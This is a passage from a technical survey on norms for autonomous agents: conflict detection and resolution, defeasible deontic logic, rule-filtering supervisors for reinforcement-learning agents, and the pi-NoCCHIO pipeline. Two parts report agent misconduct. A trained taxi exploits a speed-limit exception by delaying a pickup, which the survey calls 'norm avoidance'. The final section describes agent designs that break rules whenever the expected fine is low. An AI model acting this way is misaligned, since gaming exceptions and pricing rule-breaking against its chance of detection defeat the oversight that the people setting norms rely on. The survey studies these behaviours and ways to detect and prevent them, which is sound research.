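| For some values only | An agent must place a sensor in one zone and must not place it in another, and the zones overlap |

Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2017) survey methods for dealing with such conflicts in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*. The wedding example follows from their account of legal power, an institution's authorisation to change facts that the institution recognises. Without this power, the clerk's ceremony doesn't marry anyone, so the clerk can't fulfil the obligation even by breaking a rule.

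Under Hamner Hill's test, two norms conflict when an agent cannot comply with both. A prohibition and a permission for the same act pass this test for compatibility, because the agent can comply with both by not using the permission. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) adopts Hill's term "collision" for norms that are logically compatible but work against each other. For example, a permission not to bid collides with another norm if the agent uses the permission.

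Even two permissions can be unsafe together. Alechina and colleagues imagine traffic rules that allow a pedestrian and a vehicle to cross an intersection at the same time, so both could comply with the rules and still collide.

### Finding a conflict

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, reduce the search to three tests. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if:

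1. The agents, roles and actions match. The program looks for a substitution of variables that makes the two descriptions identical, a technique called unification.
2. At least one set of values satisfies the constraints of both norms.
3. The periods in which the norms are in force overlap.

In their example, an agent must place a sensor at a grid position (X, Y) within one zone but must not place it within another. The actions match if X and Y stand for the same numbers in both norms. Suppose also that the obligation is in force from time 1 to time 10, and the prohibition from time 8 to time 20. The other two tests then only require comparing ranges:

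| | Obligation | Prohibition | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to 50 | 5 to 60 | 10 to 50 |
| Y | 5 to 45 | 15 to 40 | 15 to 40 |
| Time | 1 to 10 | 8 to 20 | 8 to 10 |

All three ranges overlap, so the program reports a conflict. It would not do so if the prohibition began at time 11 or covered only positions with X above 50. (The article gives the overlap for X as 10 to 60, and the survey repeats this, but the obligation stops at 50.)

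To find indirect conflicts, the program needs a list of how actions are related. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' rescue scenario, evacuating people consists of gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting the people out. The program replaces the obligation to evacuate with an obligation to perform each of these actions, then repeats the tests. The obligation to fly then conflicts with a ban on flying in bad weather. The program handles delegation similarly, to check whether a task that a commander passes to a lieutenant would conflict with the lieutenant's other norms.

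The tests can also report conflicts that the agent could avoid. Under the article's definition of compliance, an agent fulfils an obligation by performing one action within its scope. The agent could therefore place the sensor at (20, 10), which is inside the obligatory zone but outside the forbidden one, or anywhere in the obligatory zone before time 8. The conflict is unavoidable only if the prohibition covers the whole obligatory zone for the whole period. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume for simplicity that a norm applies to every value of its variables, although they note that an obligation normally requires only one.

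### Narrowing a norm

Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve conflicts by "curtailment", which removes the overlap from one norm and leaves the rest of it in force. To curtail the sensor prohibition, the program takes each limit on the obligation, reverses it and adds it to a separate copy of the prohibition:

- X < 10 leaves a ban on positions with X from 5 up to 10.
- X > 50 leaves a ban on positions with X above 50 and up to 60.
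- Y < 5 leaves nothing, because the prohibition starts at Y = 15.
- Y > 45 leaves nothing, because the prohibition ends at Y = 40.

The program discards the two empty copies. The agent now has two smaller prohibitions, one on each side of the obligatory zone, both covering Y from 15 to 40.

Splitting a prohibition is harmless, because an agent that avoids a zone also avoids every part of it, but splitting an obligation can create extra work. If the program curtailed the obligation instead, it would produce one obligation for Y from 5 up to 15 and another for Y above 40 and up to 45. Under the article's definition of compliance, the agent would then have to place the same sensor twice. To prevent this, the designer could keep only one of the two obligations.

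Curtailment also doesn't make a forbidden act safer. In the rescue scenario, the program can curtail the flight ban so that the commander may fly to the stranded workers, but the weather is still bad. The team could instead ask a partner team whose helicopters the weather doesn't affect. The partner team needs intelligence that the first team must not share, so the program would have to curtail the ban on sharing. The program works out the norms for both options, and the team chooses between them.

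The number of pieces can grow quickly. If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms, each with c limits, curtailing the new norm every time can produce cⁿ pieces. For ten norms with four limits each, that is more than a million. If the new norm has four limits and the program curtails the ten existing norms instead, it produces at most 40 pieces. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely because a new norm will rarely conflict with all the others.

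Removing a norm can take just as much computation, because the program has to undo every curtailment that the norm caused. It restores the set of norms it had before adding that one, then adds all the later ones again. Santos and colleagues describe a distributed design by Gaertner and colleagues that annotates each norm with the values it no longer covers. Gaertner and colleagues report that this takes only linear time.

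### Dropping a norm

Dropping a norm is simpler than curtailing it, but it also removes the parts of the norm that caused no conflict. Without the sensor prohibition, the agent would also be allowed to place the sensor at X = 55, which the obligation does not require.

In a 2008 method by Oren, Luck and colleagues, which Santos and colleagues summarise, the agent builds a graph with a node for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. It first resolves the conflicts for which it has a preference, such as obeying its boss rather than a colleague. It then drops norms until none of those left conflict.

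Suppose norm A has the highest priority but conflicts with B, C and D, which are compatible with one another. An agent that settles conflicts one at a time by priority keeps A and drops the other three, while an agent that looks for the largest set of compatible norms drops only A. The better choice depends on whether A matters more than B, C and D together, which neither approach measures. Finding the largest compatible set is also NP-hard. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2025) combines argumentation with graph colouring, which gives linked nodes different colours, and aims to keep the most important and relevant norms.

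An agent can also leave the conflict unresolved and violate one of the norms, as in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017).

### Ranking norms

Most of the resolution methods in the survey rank norms, as defeasible logics do with a "superiority relation" between rules. Three principles for ranking come from law:

- Authority (*lex superior*): the norm from the higher authority prevails. A commander's order outranks a sergeant's.
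- Recency (*lex posterior*): the newer norm prevails.
- Specificity (*lex specialis*): the narrower norm prevails. People should not eat with their fingers, but someone eating asparagus may.

Ranking norms is easy if the agent knows who issued each one, when they issued it and which norm is narrower. But the principles can give opposite answers. Suppose that on Monday a commander bans all flights, and on Tuesday a lieutenant orders a particular helicopter flight. The helicopter stays on the ground if the agent ranks the orders by authority, but takes off if it ranks them by recency or specificity.

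The designer therefore has to rank the principles as well, or restrict when each one applies. In OWL-POLAR, a policy language that Santos and colleagues describe, the newer norm takes precedence only if both norms come from the same authority, so recency could not settle the dispute over the flight. The more specific norm takes precedence only if both norms belong to the same organisation and it can count as an exception to the more general one.

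A program's default can also rank norms. Vasconcelos and colleagues let the designer choose authority or recency as the policy for deciding which norm to curtail. If no policy applies, the program curtails the new norm, so the older one takes priority, as it would not under recency.

### What existing methods miss

All the detection methods in the survey handle direct conflicts, but they compare norms only in pairs, so they can miss conflicts that arise only among three or more norms. For example, a reviewer with eight hours left for three reviews of three hours each has time for any two but not all three. A program that compares pairs would report no conflict, while a scheduler such as N-2APL's would drop one review.

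Many methods also find indirect conflicts, but only from relationships that the designer has listed. The Conflict Checker, a Java program by Viviane Torres da Silva and Jean Zahn, supports one of the longest lists of relationships. In its extended version, an action can be a special case or part of another, exclude another, or depend on another. Most methods that handle indirect conflicts work only within one architecture. Santos and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every system.

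Four years before the survey, Alechina and colleagues reported that conflict-detection tools had been tested only in small, though fairly realistic, case studies. They also questioned whether looking for logical contradictions is enough. Suppose one norm forbids crossing a red light, and another forbids it but allows a fine as a remedy. It is unclear whether these norms conflict, because they differ only in the effect of paying the fine.

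Someone also has to turn written rules into norms before a program can compare them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a partly automatic tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from contracts in ordinary language and then classifies possible conflicts, for example as permission against prohibition.

### When is an overlap not a conflict?

Later work on indirect conflicts examines how a norm about a general act affects more particular ones. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) starts from the fact that obligations carry over to more general acts, while prohibitions carry over to more particular ones. For example, someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection, and someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables.

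Suppose your sister says you must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables in the morning. On the usual account, the two norms conflict on Monday morning and the more specific one prevails. Olson and colleagues argue that there is no conflict, because you can obey both by cooking something else. They call the specificity principle a "red herring". Their argument also fits the sensor example, where the agent can use the part of the obligatory zone that isn't forbidden.

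Norms that are logically compatible can still conflict in practice. If you must cook before noon but must not cook vegetables, you can't obey both norms when vegetables are the only food in the house. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an agent that may move but must not fly, and these norms conflict only if flying is the only way to move. To find such conflicts, an agent has to know which alternatives are available.

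When norms conflict, their order can matter. If your sister says that you can't cook vegetables and later that you must help cook them, the obligation creates an exception, so you may help but still can't cook them in any other way. If she reverses the order, the prohibition cancels the obligation. Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about such combinations of obligatory, forbidden and optional acts.

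### Norms that change over time

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) develops these ideas for agents that follow a person's changing instructions. In the running example, an agent holds medical information about a woman named Karli. Before the agent carries out a plan to share something, it checks whether Karli would permit the plan. Norms can only stop a plan, so the agent treats an obligation as a permission. If Karli says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children, it may share them but does not adopt that as a goal.

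The designer also chooses a default for acts that no norm covers. For private information, the default is that the agent must not share it.

Four theorems determine what happens when a permission and a prohibition overlap:

1. A later permission adds an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers it. Karli forbids the agent to share her medical records, then allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. It may tell him about those but nothing else.
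2. A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission that it fully covers. Karli tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children, then forbids it to share her medical records. It may no longer tell the children.
3. A narrower prohibition adds an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first. The agent may share Karli's records but may not tell her husband about her prescriptions.
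4. If the norms overlap but neither fully covers the other, the prohibition prevails in the overlap, whichever came first. The agent may share Karli's records unless doing so would upset her husband.

The last two theorems contradict the rule that the latest norm wins. Suppose Karli forbids the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions and, months later, allows it to share her medical records. The latest-norm rule would now let the agent tell him, but the theorem on narrower prohibitions still forbids it. Karli probably still wants the prohibition, because a general permission is weak evidence that she has changed her mind about her husband.

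In another example, a user called Plato tells the agent not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the agent refuses to say. This case is harder to judge because Plato may have meant to make an exception for juice.

The specificity principle doesn't match the theorems either. The instruction about Karli's children is more specific than the later ban on sharing her records, but the ban prevails. In general, a prohibition prevails unless it fully covers a later permission. This rule suits privacy, where withholding information usually does less harm than revealing it, but it would be a poor rule if Karli's children needed to know about a hereditary illness.

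Olson and colleagues implemented the rules in SocialBot, a chat agent on Microsoft Teams that answers questions about users' preferences. They tested it on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering the different types of conflict, and it answered every question correctly. Because the researchers decided the correct answers themselves, the result shows that SocialBot applies their rules reliably, but not that the rules capture what people mean. The test also involved only one action, sharing preferences.

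The method considers one person's norms at a time, so it can't decide what to do if Karli permits something that her husband forbids. It also relies on background knowledge about which acts are included in others. For example, unless the agent knows that sharing a prescription counts as sharing a medical record, it can't tell that a ban on sharing medical records also covers prescriptions.

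## How does defeasible deontic logic turn conflicting rules into goals?

An agent that uses defeasible deontic logic finds its goals by comparing the rules for each possible conclusion with the rules for the opposite. A conclusion follows only if some rule supports it and every opposing rule either doesn't apply or is weaker than a supporting one. If two opposing rules are equally strong, neither conclusion follows. In the same situation, BOID produces two extensions and has to choose between them, whereas defeasible logic always gives a single set of conclusions.

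### Rules that other rules can defeat

Defeasible logic by itself has no obligations or goals. It has five parts:

| Part | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | | Today is a weekday. |
| Strict rule, which has no exceptions | → | A cancelled train is not running. |
| Defeasible rule, which holds unless something stronger opposes it | ⇒ | On weekdays, the train runs. |
| Defeater, which can block a conclusion but never support one | ⇝ | After a storm warning, the train might not be running. |
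| Superiority relation, which ranks pairs of rules | > | The rule about minimum service outranks the rule about strikes. |

The agent accepts a conclusion q outright if q follows from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise it needs a defeasible proof, written +∂q, which has three conditions:

1. The facts and strict rules do not establish ¬q.
2. There is a strict or defeasible rule r for q, and r is applicable. In symbols, ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] such that r is applicable.
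3. Every rule s for ¬q either is discarded or is weaker than some applicable rule t for q. In symbols, ∀s ∈ R[¬q], s is discarded or ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] such that t is applicable and t > s.

A rule is applicable when the agent has proved all its conditions, and discarded when the agent has shown that it can't prove one of them. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues describe such a proof in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* as an argument in three phases: a case for the conclusion, the counter-arguments, and a rebuttal of each counter-argument.

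Suppose a commuter's agent has four rules for predicting whether the train is running:

- r1: weekday ⇒ running
- r2: strike ⇒ ¬running
- r3: minimum service ⇒ running
- r4: storm warning ⇝ ¬running

The designer has also stated that r3 > r2. Today is a weekday, there is a strike, and the government has ordered a minimum service.

Rule r1 supports "running", so the second condition holds. Rule r2 is applicable and opposes "running". Although r1 doesn't outrank r2, r3 does, and any supporting rule can provide the rebuttal. There is no storm warning, so the agent discards r4 and concludes that the train is running.

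Without the minimum service order, r1 and r2 would conflict with no ranking between them, and the agent would reach no conclusion. If the order stands but there is a storm warning, r4 applies and no rule outranks it, so the agent can no longer conclude that the train is running. It can't conclude that the train isn't running either, because r4 only blocks conclusions and r2 still doesn't outrank r1 or r3.

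### Adding intentions and obligations

In *BIO Logical Agents* (2007), Governatori and Rotolo rebuilt BOID's agent types in this logic, using beliefs, intentions and obligations. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) restates their agent logic compactly. The agent logic adds three things to ordinary defeasible logic.

First, every rule has a mode. A belief rule yields a plain statement about the world, an obligation rule yields an obligation, and an intention rule yields an intention. The agent that wants to smoke in its office would have these rules:

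- ⇒_BEL non-smoking area
- non-smoking area ⇒_OBL ¬smoke
- ⇒_INT smoke

Second, a conversion relation lets the agent use a rule of one mode to reach conclusions of another. If the agent intends a and has the belief rule a ⇒_BEL b, it can conclude that it intends b. An agent that intends to go to Madrid and believes that Madrid is in Spain therefore intends to go to Spain.

Conversion can produce too many intentions. An agent that intends to see the dentist and believes the visit will hurt would also intend the pain. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, accept this result, because someone who knows that pain is a necessary step towards getting better does intend it. For other side effects, the designer can add a stronger rule that blocks the conclusion. BOID*, by contrast, kept the pain of the dental visit out of what the agent wants.

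Third, a conflict relation determines which mode prevails when two modes conflict. It reproduces BOID's realistic, social and selfish agents, but with intentions instead of desires. For example, a social agent drops its intention to smoke when that intention conflicts with an obligation.

A social agent can still end up violating its obligations. Suppose an agent intends to drive to the market and believes that if it drives there, it will park on the square, where parking is forbidden. The obligation blocks the converted intention to park but not the intention to drive, so the agent arrives at the square anyway. To avoid this, the agent would have to work out which of its earlier intentions to give up, and n intentions have 2ⁿ possible combinations.

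Governatori and Rotolo conclude that the notion of a social agent either requires more complex computations or has philosophical drawbacks. In *Norm Compliance of Rule-Based Cognitive Agents*, Rotolo has the agent reconsider its intentions, using belief revision techniques to change the rules it deliberates with.

### Obligations that repair a violation

The rules so far don't say what an agent must do after a violation. For this, Governatori and Rotolo introduced the operator ⊙ in 2006, which links an obligation to the one that compensates for its violation. A delivery contract could contain this rule:

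order ⇒_OBL on time ⊙ pay penalty ⊙ refund

The company must deliver on time. If it doesn't, it must pay a penalty, and if it doesn't pay the penalty, it must refund the customer. The penalty and the refund are contrary-to-duty obligations.

Standard deontic logic has trouble with such chains. In that logic, O(p) means that p is true in every ideal world. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that four harmless statements can then contradict each other. Applied to the delivery, they are:

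1. O(on time): the company must deliver on time.
2. O(on time → ¬penalty): it ought to be that if the company delivers on time, it pays no penalty.
3. ¬on time → O(penalty): if the company is late, it must pay a penalty.
4. ¬on time: the company is late.

The first two statements imply O(¬penalty), and the last two imply O(penalty). Standard deontic logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations, so the four statements can't all be true. Rewriting the third as O(¬on time → penalty) removes the contradiction, but this version follows from the first statement alone. So does O(¬on time → the company burns down its warehouse), because an ideal world contains no late deliveries.

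The chain avoids this because the duty to pay arises only from an actual violation, so it does not apply in the ideal case. The second statement becomes the rule "on time ⇒_OBL ¬pay penalty", which the agent discards when the delivery is late. The agent then derives both the original obligation and the duty to pay, so its conclusions, unlike BOID's, show that it has violated something.

However, the 2015 definition of the operator can trigger the penalty too early. The agent moves on to the next item if the previous one is obligatory and the agent can't prove that it has been fulfilled. On the day of the order, the agent can't prove that the delivery will be on time, so it would already derive a duty to pay the penalty. The designer can prevent this by adding the belief rule "order ⇒_BEL on time", which makes the agent assume on-time delivery until it learns otherwise.

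### From preferences to goals

Governatori and colleagues also use ⊙ to rank what an agent would like. In their example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday:

saturday ⇒_OUT visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch movie

OUT stands for "outcome". Alice would most like to visit John, but would settle for visiting her parents, or failing that, for a movie at home. In the BDI model and BOID, the designer supplies desires and intentions separately. Here the agent derives both from this one chain, using its beliefs and obligations as filters. Suppose John is away and a quarantine order forbids visits to Alice's parents:

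| Attitude | Definition | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Any item in the chain, unless a stronger rule supports the opposite | All three |
| Goal | The most preferred desire in the chain | Visit John |
| Intention | The most preferred item that her beliefs do not rule out | Visit parents |
| Social intention | The most preferred item that neither her beliefs nor her obligations rule out | Watch movie |

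A goal in this sense can be impossible to achieve. For example, Alice still has the goal of visiting John even when he is away. Goals in other architectures are closer to this framework's intentions.

Two chains can also conflict. If John is ill, another rule makes Alice prefer not to visit him, or at most to visit briefly. She then desires both to visit and not to visit. If neither rule outranks the other, neither chain produces a goal. If she hasn't seen John for a long time and ranks the first rule higher, her goal is to visit him, and the short visit becomes the goal of the other chain.

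The agent doesn't have to be social. In another version, John is confined to his home for a minor crime, and the law forbids visitors. Alice then has an intention to visit John and a social intention to visit her parents. Governatori and colleagues let the agent or its designer choose between them. The logic therefore identifies the best lawful option and the best unlawful one, but it cannot weigh the difference between them against a sanction.

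### Why the logic is fast

Governatori and colleagues prove that an agent can compute all these attitudes in linear time, so doubling the size of the rule set roughly doubles the computing time. The model-checking problems in the section on compliance are much harder.

The speed depends on a restricted language:

- Conditions are lists joined by "and". An agent can't record that a patient is in one of two wards without knowing which.
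- Rules have no variables, so the designer or a program has to write out a separate rule for every object and position.
- An obligation can be a condition of a rule, but it can't be part of the content of another obligation. "The landlord must permit the tenant to keep a cat" has no direct translation.
- The superiority relation compares rules in pairs. It can't express that three minor norms together outweigh one major norm.

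The first three restrictions seem tolerable for many practical rule sets, because a program can generate the missing rules. The last restriction matters more for an agent that has to choose which norm to violate.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic to supervise an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, and these choices form its policy. A designer can penalise violations during training, but this doesn't guarantee compliance, and the agent has to be retrained whenever a norm changes.

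The supervisor instead leaves the trained policy alone and filters its options. In the test, the agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man under a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts. Eating a ghost is possible only while it is "scared", after Pac-Man has eaten a power pellet. At each step, the following happens:

1. The agent sends the supervisor the positions of the characters and the moves available (north, south, east, west or stop).
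2. The supervisor translates these into facts and generates rules that connect moves to norms. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach to the north and Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, then Pac-Man must not go north.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves are obligatory and which are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the moves that would violate a norm, and the policy picks the one with the highest expected reward from the rest.

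The ghosts move at random, so the supervisor is cautious and forbids any move that could lead to eating one.

If every move would violate a norm, the supervisor tries to choose the least bad one. It assumes in turn that each move is obligatory, counts the rules that SPINdle then applies, and subtracts the number of rules that the assumption defeats. It chooses the move with the highest score. This method is quick to compute but crude, because a norm written as two rules counts twice.

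The maze had 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Pac-Man earned 10 points for a food pellet, 200 for a scared ghost and 500 for winning, and lost 500 for being caught and 1 for each time step. Neufeld and colleagues used a "safe" policy, which had learned to avoid all ghosts, and a "hungry" one, which had learned to eat scared ghosts. They ran 100 games for each test:

| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
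|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | Eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungry | Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | Eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0 | 0.88 |

With the filter, the hungry policy went from eating 170 ghosts in 100 games to eating none. Its average score fell by 292 points. It lost 340 points per game by not eating ghosts but regained about 50 by winning five more games in 100, so the norm had little effect on the score beyond the lost ghost points.

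The remaining violations happened when Pac-Man had no compliant move or couldn't recognise that a move would lead to a violation. He could run out of compliant moves if two scared ghosts trapped him or one cornered him. He could also eat a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. He couldn't recognise this violation in advance because the ghost wasn't yet scared when he chose the move, so the rule against eating it didn't apply.

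The supervisor logs every violation, and from these logs Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where compliance could become impossible. They added a norm against entering these places, without retraining the policy. They report that this eliminated the violations, but the count only fell from one blue ghost in 100 games to none, which could easily be chance. The lower win rate in the last test could also be chance.

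### Two objections to the filter

Someone has to supply the rules and their priorities. Even one norm in a simple maze needed rules for every direction and for what counts as being within reach, and later a list of danger spots. As with the compliance proofs, a valid proof from faulty rules can still give the wrong answer, but here the designer can at least use the proof to find which rule to correct.

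The other objection is that the supervisor checks only the next move, so Pac-Man can walk into a conflict just as the hospital robot did. The supervisor lets him enter a corridor where scared ghosts will trap him, because entering it violates no norm. Benoît Alcaraz makes this criticism in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis presented in March 2026. He adds that the policy has learned to predict only rewards, so when every move is illegal, it can't be used to predict which one will lead to fewer violations later. The norm against danger spots is a partial remedy, but a person had to read the reports and find the traps first.

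### Training with norms

Later designs mostly bring the norms into training, so the agent can learn to avoid such traps. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor during training to determine which actions to punish. The learning method couldn't handle the full game, so the test used a 5-by-3 grid with a single ghost. The norm was also more abstract. Pac-Man had to be "benevolent", and further rules defined eating a person as not benevolent.

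*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) kept the filter but replaced SPINdle with DLV, a reasoner for another rule language, answer set programming. It also forbade Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could run into him, so the designers again had to anticipate a trap by hand. The evaluation covered 1,000 games.

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) dropped the theorem prover, wrote norms in temporal logic and penalised the agent for each violation. In their case studies, agents learned to handle contrary-to-duty obligations, but designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error, and any change to the norms required retraining. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld et al. (2025) addressed both problems by treating each norm as a separate objective.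 An algorithm chooses the penalties, the designer can rank and update the norms, and the method formally guarantees that the agent minimises violations.

These methods suited fairly small environments. To handle larger ones, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combined restraining bolts with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

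### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, separates the agent from a "judge" that detects violations. The judge uses formal argumentation instead of defeasible deontic logic, but it handles exceptions similarly. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, contributes arguments about when a norm applies. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's argument "this vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm, and the police's argument "there is a parking spot nearby" attacks the company's argument, so if there is a spot nearby, the exception fails and the norm applies.

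During training, the agent learns two numbers for each action: the total reward it can expect and the total violations it can expect, including later ones. It then selects the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the most rewarding of these. In Alcaraz's example, a taxi has to pick up a customer near a parking spot, and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
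|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. The same method would keep Pac-Man out of the corridor with the trap if he had met the trap often enough in training.

Alcaraz tested the pipeline on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79. In a variant without a time penalty before the pick-up, it scored the maximum of 140.5, also without violations.

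In that variant, however, the taxi had learned to exploit an exception. The speed limit didn't apply if the taxi was carrying a passenger in the evening, because the passenger would then be late. The taxi therefore waited until evening to collect the passenger so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". A violation count can't detect it, since the taxi never breaks a norm that is in force.

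As a remedy, Alcaraz proposes that the agent also learn how likely each action is to lead to an exception. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than an available alternative would have. An agent that waits for evening is responsible under this definition, but one delayed by a traffic jam is not. The definition also allows for legitimate reasons to trigger an exception, such as another task that the agent can't complete otherwise.

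The pipeline partly reduces the work of supplying rules. An algorithm called ARIA learns exceptions from records of past behaviour and produces the graph of arguments that the judge needs. The designer still has to identify the norms and rank the stakeholders in case their arguments attack each other.

Learning is also less flexible than the filter. A person can switch a known norm on or off after training, and the simulated taxi adapted when Alcaraz switched the speed limit on and off at random. But the taxi can't follow a norm that was absent from its training, whereas the designer of the Pac-Man supervisor can add a new norm by writing a few rules.

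## When does an agent decide to violate a norm?

An agent violates a norm when its decision rule ranks violation above compliance. Designers disagree about what that rule should include. Some have the agent compare only the goals at stake, others have it also weigh the chance of getting caught, and others have it ignore the sanction and test whether the violation is justified.

The rules differ in the following case. An agent driving a delivery van is stuck in traffic next to an empty bus lane that is closed to vans. Taking the lane would get a parcel delivered on time, which is worth 40 to the agent. The fine is 100. A camera catches 30% of the vans that use the lane, or 50% after an upgrade.

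### Comparing the goals at stake

*Social Power and Norms* (Lopez y Lopez, 2003) models agents that compare goals by importance, which depends on the agent's motivations. A punishment influences such an agent only if it would hinder one of the agent's goals, and a reward only if it would help one. For example, promising a child spinach pie for cleaning his room has no effect if he doesn't like spinach.

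An agent with the "pressured" strategy decides as follows:

| Would complying hinder a goal? | Would the punishment hinder a goal? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Comply |
| No | No | Violate |
| Yes | Yes, a more important one | Comply |
| Yes | No, or only a less important one | Violate |

In the second row, the agent breaks even a norm that doesn't conflict with its goals, because nothing pressures it to comply.

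In the van's case, complying hinders punctual delivery, a goal with an importance of 40. If the fine would use up the money for repairing the van, a goal with an importance of 100, the agent stays out of the bus lane. It does so at both detection rates, because the model assumes for simplicity that every violation is punished. If the van's owner has plenty of money, the fine hinders no goal and the agent takes the lane.

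Because of the same assumption, an agent that decides to violate a norm immediately drops the goals that the punishment would hinder. A van that accepted the fine would cancel its repair even if the camera had missed the van.

Lopez y Lopez also defined eight other strategies:

- Social agents comply with every norm, and rebellious agents with none.
- Fearful agents comply with any norm that carries a punishment, and greedy agents with any that carries a reward, whether or not it affects their goals.
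- Opportunistic agents resemble pressured ones but consider rewards instead of punishments.
- Simple imitators do what another agent did under the same norm. Reasoned imitators also look at the result, so they copy a violation that went unpunished.
- Reciprocating agents comply if the norm benefits agents whose own compliance has benefited them.

A "selfish" agent combines the pressured and opportunistic strategies. The printed formula joins the two tests with "and", which leaves the agent without a decision when only one of them favours compliance, but the accompanying text shows that either test should be enough. The agent never adds the value of a reward to that of avoiding a punishment. If the punishment would hinder a goal worth 30 and the reward would advance another worth 30, the agent still violates a norm that hinders a goal worth 40, although complying would benefit goals worth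 60 in total.

Lopez y Lopez simulated societies of social, rebellious, selfish and "social-selfish" agents, which are selfish only about norms that conflict with their goals. Each test ran for 500 steps with ten norms, and the share of norms that conflicted with goals varied from none to all. In societies of a single kind, rebellious agents achieved the fewest goals, because nobody fulfilled the duties that would have helped others. Rebellious agents living among agents of another kind achieved more goals than their neighbours, even though the program punished every violation. One likely reason is that the program chose punishments at random, so some would not have hindered the agent's goals.

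### Comparing expected values

The pressured strategy ignores the camera. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, included the probability of detection in 2010. In the simplest case, an agent with a gain g, a detection probability p and a sanction s violates the norm if:

g > p × s

At a detection rate of 0.3, the van's expected sanction is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than 40, so the agent takes the bus lane. At 0.5, the expected sanction is 50, so the agent complies. The decision changes at a detection rate of 0.4.

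The full method uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The agent does the following:

1. It chooses which norms to consider violating. For all the others, it removes the actions that would violate them.
2. For each norm it is considering, it copies the MDP and changes the copy to represent the world after it has been caught. Some actions may no longer be available, or may have different results.
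3. It connects the original to the copies. A violating action leads into the copy with probability p and stays in the original with probability 1 − p.
4. It calculates the expected reward of each state and finds the best policy.

The sanction here changes the agent's future options, so it doesn't need an assigned value. If the penalty were a week without a licence, the agent would work out what it could no longer deliver that week.

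An MDP can also represent cases where getting caught removes the gain from a violation. The calculation above assumes that the van still arrives on time if the camera catches it. If the police turn the van back instead, the expected value of the violation at a detection rate of 0.3 is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2, so the agent complies.

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues applied normative MDPs to electronic contracts in 2012, so that an agent could estimate a contract's value and the risk of violations before signing. Two years later, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi examined how much to spend on detecting violations. They simulated ten self-interested agents travelling along one-way lanes. When the system detected an agent going the wrong way, it turned the agent around and fined it.

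The agents knew the detection probability, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.13. Income from fines exceeded the cost of enforcement up to a probability of about 0.09, and profit was highest at 0.03. Fagundes and colleagues warn that such weak enforcement could cause enough coordination problems to make the norms ineffective. They report costs and income but not how often the agents violated the norms or got in each other's way. The size of the fine is unclear because it is 0.1 reward units in the text but 1.0 in the formal norm.

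### Accepting the norms that fit together

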